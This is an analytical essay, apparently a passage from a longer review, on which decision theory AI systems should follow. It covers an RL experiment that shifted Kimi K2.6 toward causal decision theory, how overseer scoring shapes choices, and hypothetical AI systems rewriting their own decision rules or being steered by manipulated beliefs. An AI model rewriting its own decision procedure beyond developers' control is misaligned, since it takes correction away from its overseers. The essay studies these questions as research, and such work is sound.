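*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which a full-sized language model, Kimi K2.6, played prisoner's dilemmas against what it knew was a copy of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other lost 1. Some of the 32 prompts presented the game as a story, such as two stallholders deciding whether to cut their prices.

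For each prompt, the experimenters collected 16 answers and graded each one by its average payoff against the other 15. They then made answers with above-average grades more likely. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07, and each defector averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection whenever the answers differ. If all 16 cooperate, each averages 1, but no answer is above average, so training doesn't reinforce cooperation. Like a causalist, the experimenters compared the two acts while holding the other answers fixed.

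After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Kimi answered that cooperating with a copy was irrational in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when the experimenters asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi answered no every time, before and after training.

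This is good evidence that training on games can change what a model says about philosophy. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens in practice, because the experimenters built the games to produce the effect with as little effort as possible. They think ordinary multi-agent training would push models towards CDT more weakly, and that developers might easily train the tendency away. For comparison, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each named FDT 100 times out of 100.

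The way developers grade a system can matter as much as the games it plays. Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an agent tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer, its choices depend on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses for scoring. Suppose an overseer can't see into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and scores each act by its causal expected value, using a fixed probability that the box is full. Taking both boxes always gets the higher score, so even a system that follows EDT takes both. If the overseer instead waits until the box is opened and scores the system by the money it received, the same system takes only the opaque box.

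### Which theory is correct and which to build

Someone who accepts causal decision theory (CDT) may still want AI systems that don't follow it, because the decision rule she gives a system will affect later predictions. If she expects good predictors to examine the system after its release, she should, by CDT, build one that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, even though she thinks that taking one box is irrational.

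The same reasoning applies to copies, because their designer can affect what both of them do. With the payoffs from Kimi's training, two cooperators earn a total of 2 and two defectors earn nothing, so a designer who wants the highest total builds cooperators. Both CDT and EDT recommend this choice, although they recommend different actions to the copies themselves.

The theories can still disagree about what a designer should build. If a rival designer who thinks much as she does is deciding whether to make his system cooperate with hers, the two designers are themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. The theories may also disagree about cases in which someone made a prediction before she started work.

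In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill separates the question of which decision theory is correct from the question "what should we code into an AI?" He expects the answer to the second to be "far messier" than CDT, EDT or FDT, because it will depend on facts about the world and on the system's computing power. For example, a system that must act within a second can't compare every possible policy, whichever theory is correct. The two questions are much more closely related for someone who agrees with Greene that theories should be judged by their results.

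No theory is best for every problem, but a designer still has to decide what to do. She could build an updateless agent, choose the theory that suits the problems she expects, have the system hedge between theories, or leave the question open for now.

### Building an updateless agent

A designer makes her choice before the system has observed anything, so the score she has reason to care about is the ex ante one, which a person facing two full boxes might dismiss as irrelevant. If the system shares her prior and its payoffs depend only on its own policy, no other theory will do better than UDT by her own expectations. An updateless agent also doesn't need to spend money restraining its later self.

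Some objections to UDT are weaker for machines than for people. Dai thinks the argument from Bomb has some force when the agent cares only about whichever copy is "me", but he limits this concession to humans. A designer can give an AI system values that don't favour one copy over another. She would lose a system in the rare case where the predictor made a mistake, but would save $100 in nearly every other case.

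The main objection to updateless agents is that nobody knows how to build one. Such an agent needs to know which other things in the world run its procedure, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it displays a minus sign exactly where the ordinary one doesn't. Nothing inside either machine determines whether the foreign calculator's minus sign means "negative", in which case the two follow different procedures, or "positive", in which case they follow the same one and write the answer differently.

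The designer of an AI system faces the same difficulty, because two instances of a model may have different instructions, one may be a compressed version of the other, or one may have had an extra month of training. An updateless agent needs some way to decide to what extent each instance counts as running its own decision procedure.

MacAskill also objects that a tiny change can reverse FDT's recommendation. Some physical process might both make people take one box and fill that box, in which case FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process gradually became more like a predictor reasoning about the chooser, FDT would at some point switch to recommending one box. This is less troubling if the dependence comes in degrees, because the two options would be almost equally good where the recommendation changes. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to measure those degrees.

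Demski acknowledges that the case for UDT's optimality doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics, and an AI system will face both. Other agents may race to commit first, and a mistake in the system's prior could still affect its decisions long after it had enough evidence to recognize the mistake.

### Choosing for the problems expected

A designer could instead list the problems the system is likely to face and choose the theory that does best on them. A program that routes parcels through a warehouse may never encounter anything that predicts its behavior, in which case CDT and EDT will work equally well. But a self-driving car will encounter thousands of drivers who learn to predict what it does.

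The choice of decision theory should depend on how often the system will face each problem and how much is at stake. Suppose a designer is choosing between CDT and EDT for a purchasing agent that might face the Adversarial Offer or the Newcomb Coin Toss. On average, EDT does $0.25 better than CDT in the first and $2,000 worse in the second. She should prefer EDT only if she expects the agent to face more than 8,000 Adversarial Offers for every Newcomb Coin Toss.

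Like the policy-maker in Sjölander's comparison, someone choosing a decision theory for an AI system needs to know how predictions would change if she changed the theory. She may not be able to learn this from data on existing systems, as with the self-driving cars that drove carefully only on some days. Sjölander makes a related point about the expected values agents use: an agent's model of the world comes before the act and helps cause it, so people can make the facts match the model by acting on it.

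The main weakness of this approach is that the list of problems depends on the decision theory she chooses. If she releases a purchasing agent that follows CDT, sellers who find out have a reason to start making Adversarial Offers, which could make a rare problem common. General-purpose systems also face situations nobody listed, and she still has to decide what "does best" means.

### Hedging between theories

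In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that someone unsure which decision theory is right should take into account how much is at stake according to each. Their main example is a medical version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A 99% accurate predictor has put ten doses in box B if it predicted that the chooser would take only box B, and none otherwise.

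By EDT's calculation, taking only box B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average, and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1. EDT therefore favours taking only box B by 8.8 lives, while CDT favours taking both by one life. If the chooser weights these differences by her credence in each theory, she should take only box B once her credence in EDT is above 1/9.8, or about 10%.

Now suppose her credence in EDT is only 1%. The weighted stakes are 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives for taking one box and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for taking both, so she should take both. To change this, EDT's stakes would have to be more than 11.25 times as large. But other people may face similar choices, now or in the distant future, and some of them may think as she does. If her taking one box makes each of them just one percentage point more likely to do the same, each adds 0.088 lives to EDT's stakes. With 1,025 such people,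 EDT's stakes reach that threshold. CDT's stakes stay at one life, because she can't affect what the others do.

MacAskill and colleagues think these numbers are conservative, citing an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ more human lives. An AI system wouldn't need to count future lives, since a data centre might contain more than 1,025 copies of it.

The wager assumes that hedging between decision theories is reasonable. "The Evidentialist's Wager" supports this assumption with a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT values both choices at $990,000, while CDT values taking both boxes at $980,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Someone who is 90% sure of EDT has nothing to lose by taking both boxes, and it seems she should. But if she considered only the theory she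 found most likely, she would have no reason to prefer taking both.

The most serious objection to hedging is that it leads to a regress. Hedging requires a rule for combining theories, and people can be just as unsure about that rule as about CDT and EDT. They would then need another rule for combining the rules, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.

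The stakes also have to be compared on a common scale. One way to do this is to assume that both theories value outcomes in the same way and differ only over probabilities. This assumption can lower EDT's stakes, even though it may seem biased in EDT's favour. Suppose one box holds $10,000 for charity and a second holds $20,000 or nothing. The chooser has an evil twin who always chooses as she does, but plays for half as much and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. EDT then favours taking only the second box by just $4,800, while CDT still favours taking both by $10,000.

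In an infinite universe, even EDT's advice is unclear, because infinitely many people get the cure whichever choice the chooser and her duplicates make. To preserve the wager, MacAskill and colleagues adopt a principle on which they compare outcomes over ever larger regions around the chooser. They admit that it conflicts with another very plausible principle, that an outcome is better if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off.

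The effect of hedging would depend on what an AI system values. The wager assumes an altruistic agent, so it gives no extra reason for one-boxing to a system that cares only about its own user's profits. An altruistic system would act on a theory it thinks 99% likely to be false whenever it believed that enough similar agents existed. This creates a new weakness, because anyone who could change its estimate of how many there are could change what it did.

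### Leaving the question open

A designer who finds none of these options convincing could postpone the decision. She could train the system to reason carefully about decision theory and to put off anything irreversible, such as making binding commitments to other agents or rewriting its own decision rule. People or later AI systems might come to understand the subject better in the meantime, and the delay would do little harm if none of these actions is urgent.

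But a system always has some tendencies, even if nobody chose them. According to the proposal on Manifund, AI developers mostly don't think about decision theory, so they might train a system towards CDT without noticing. The team adds that developers might also do this deliberately to make a system easier to control, and thinks this can be compatible with the team's aims if developers are careful.

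Those early tendencies can last, because a CDT agent that rewrites itself adopts a rule that it will endorse from then on. Suppose two equally intelligent AI systems each face 100 ordinary Newcomb problems with predictors that are 90% accurate. In 40 of them, the predictor examined the system before it had a chance to rewrite itself. A system that began with UDT takes one box every time and averages a total of $90 million. A system that began with CDT rewrites itself to take one box only in the other 60, and averages about $58 million. More intelligence wouldn't close the gap, because the system that began with CDT has made no mistake by its own standard.

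A system's views can also spread to people and to other systems. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld point out that most people know little about decision theory and can talk to a language model more easily than to an expert. Models have also helped write documents that describe how models should behave. Askell and Carlsmith list several Claude models among the contributors to *Claude's constitution*, the document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models.

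Some promises to wait can cause lock-in. Suppose a system promises to do whatever a wiser version of its present self would have wanted, where "wiser" means having thought for longer while still choosing priors the way it does now. If it later concludes that it shouldn't represent its beliefs as priors, the promise still ties it to the old method. It could instead promise to follow any improvement in its standards, but then it would need a way to tell improvements from other changes. No experiment can check whether a change is an improvement, and asking other copies of itself wouldn't help because they share its assumptions.

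Developers are at less risk of lock-in as long as they, not the system, decide when its theory changes. A person who retrains a CDT system doesn't have to accept its view of which replacement would be best. Developers could also test the system's attitudes before and after each stage of training, as the experimenters did with Kimi. However, Kimi's answers about LessWrong show that one wording of a question can miss a change that another reveals.

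If they find such a change, it is less clear what they should train a system towards. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld want to reduce accidental leanings towards CDT, and think this is too urgent to leave to future people with better AI assistants. Thomas Larsen, who helped fund their work, thinks the subject is so difficult that they may make no progress, and that even progress might not help.
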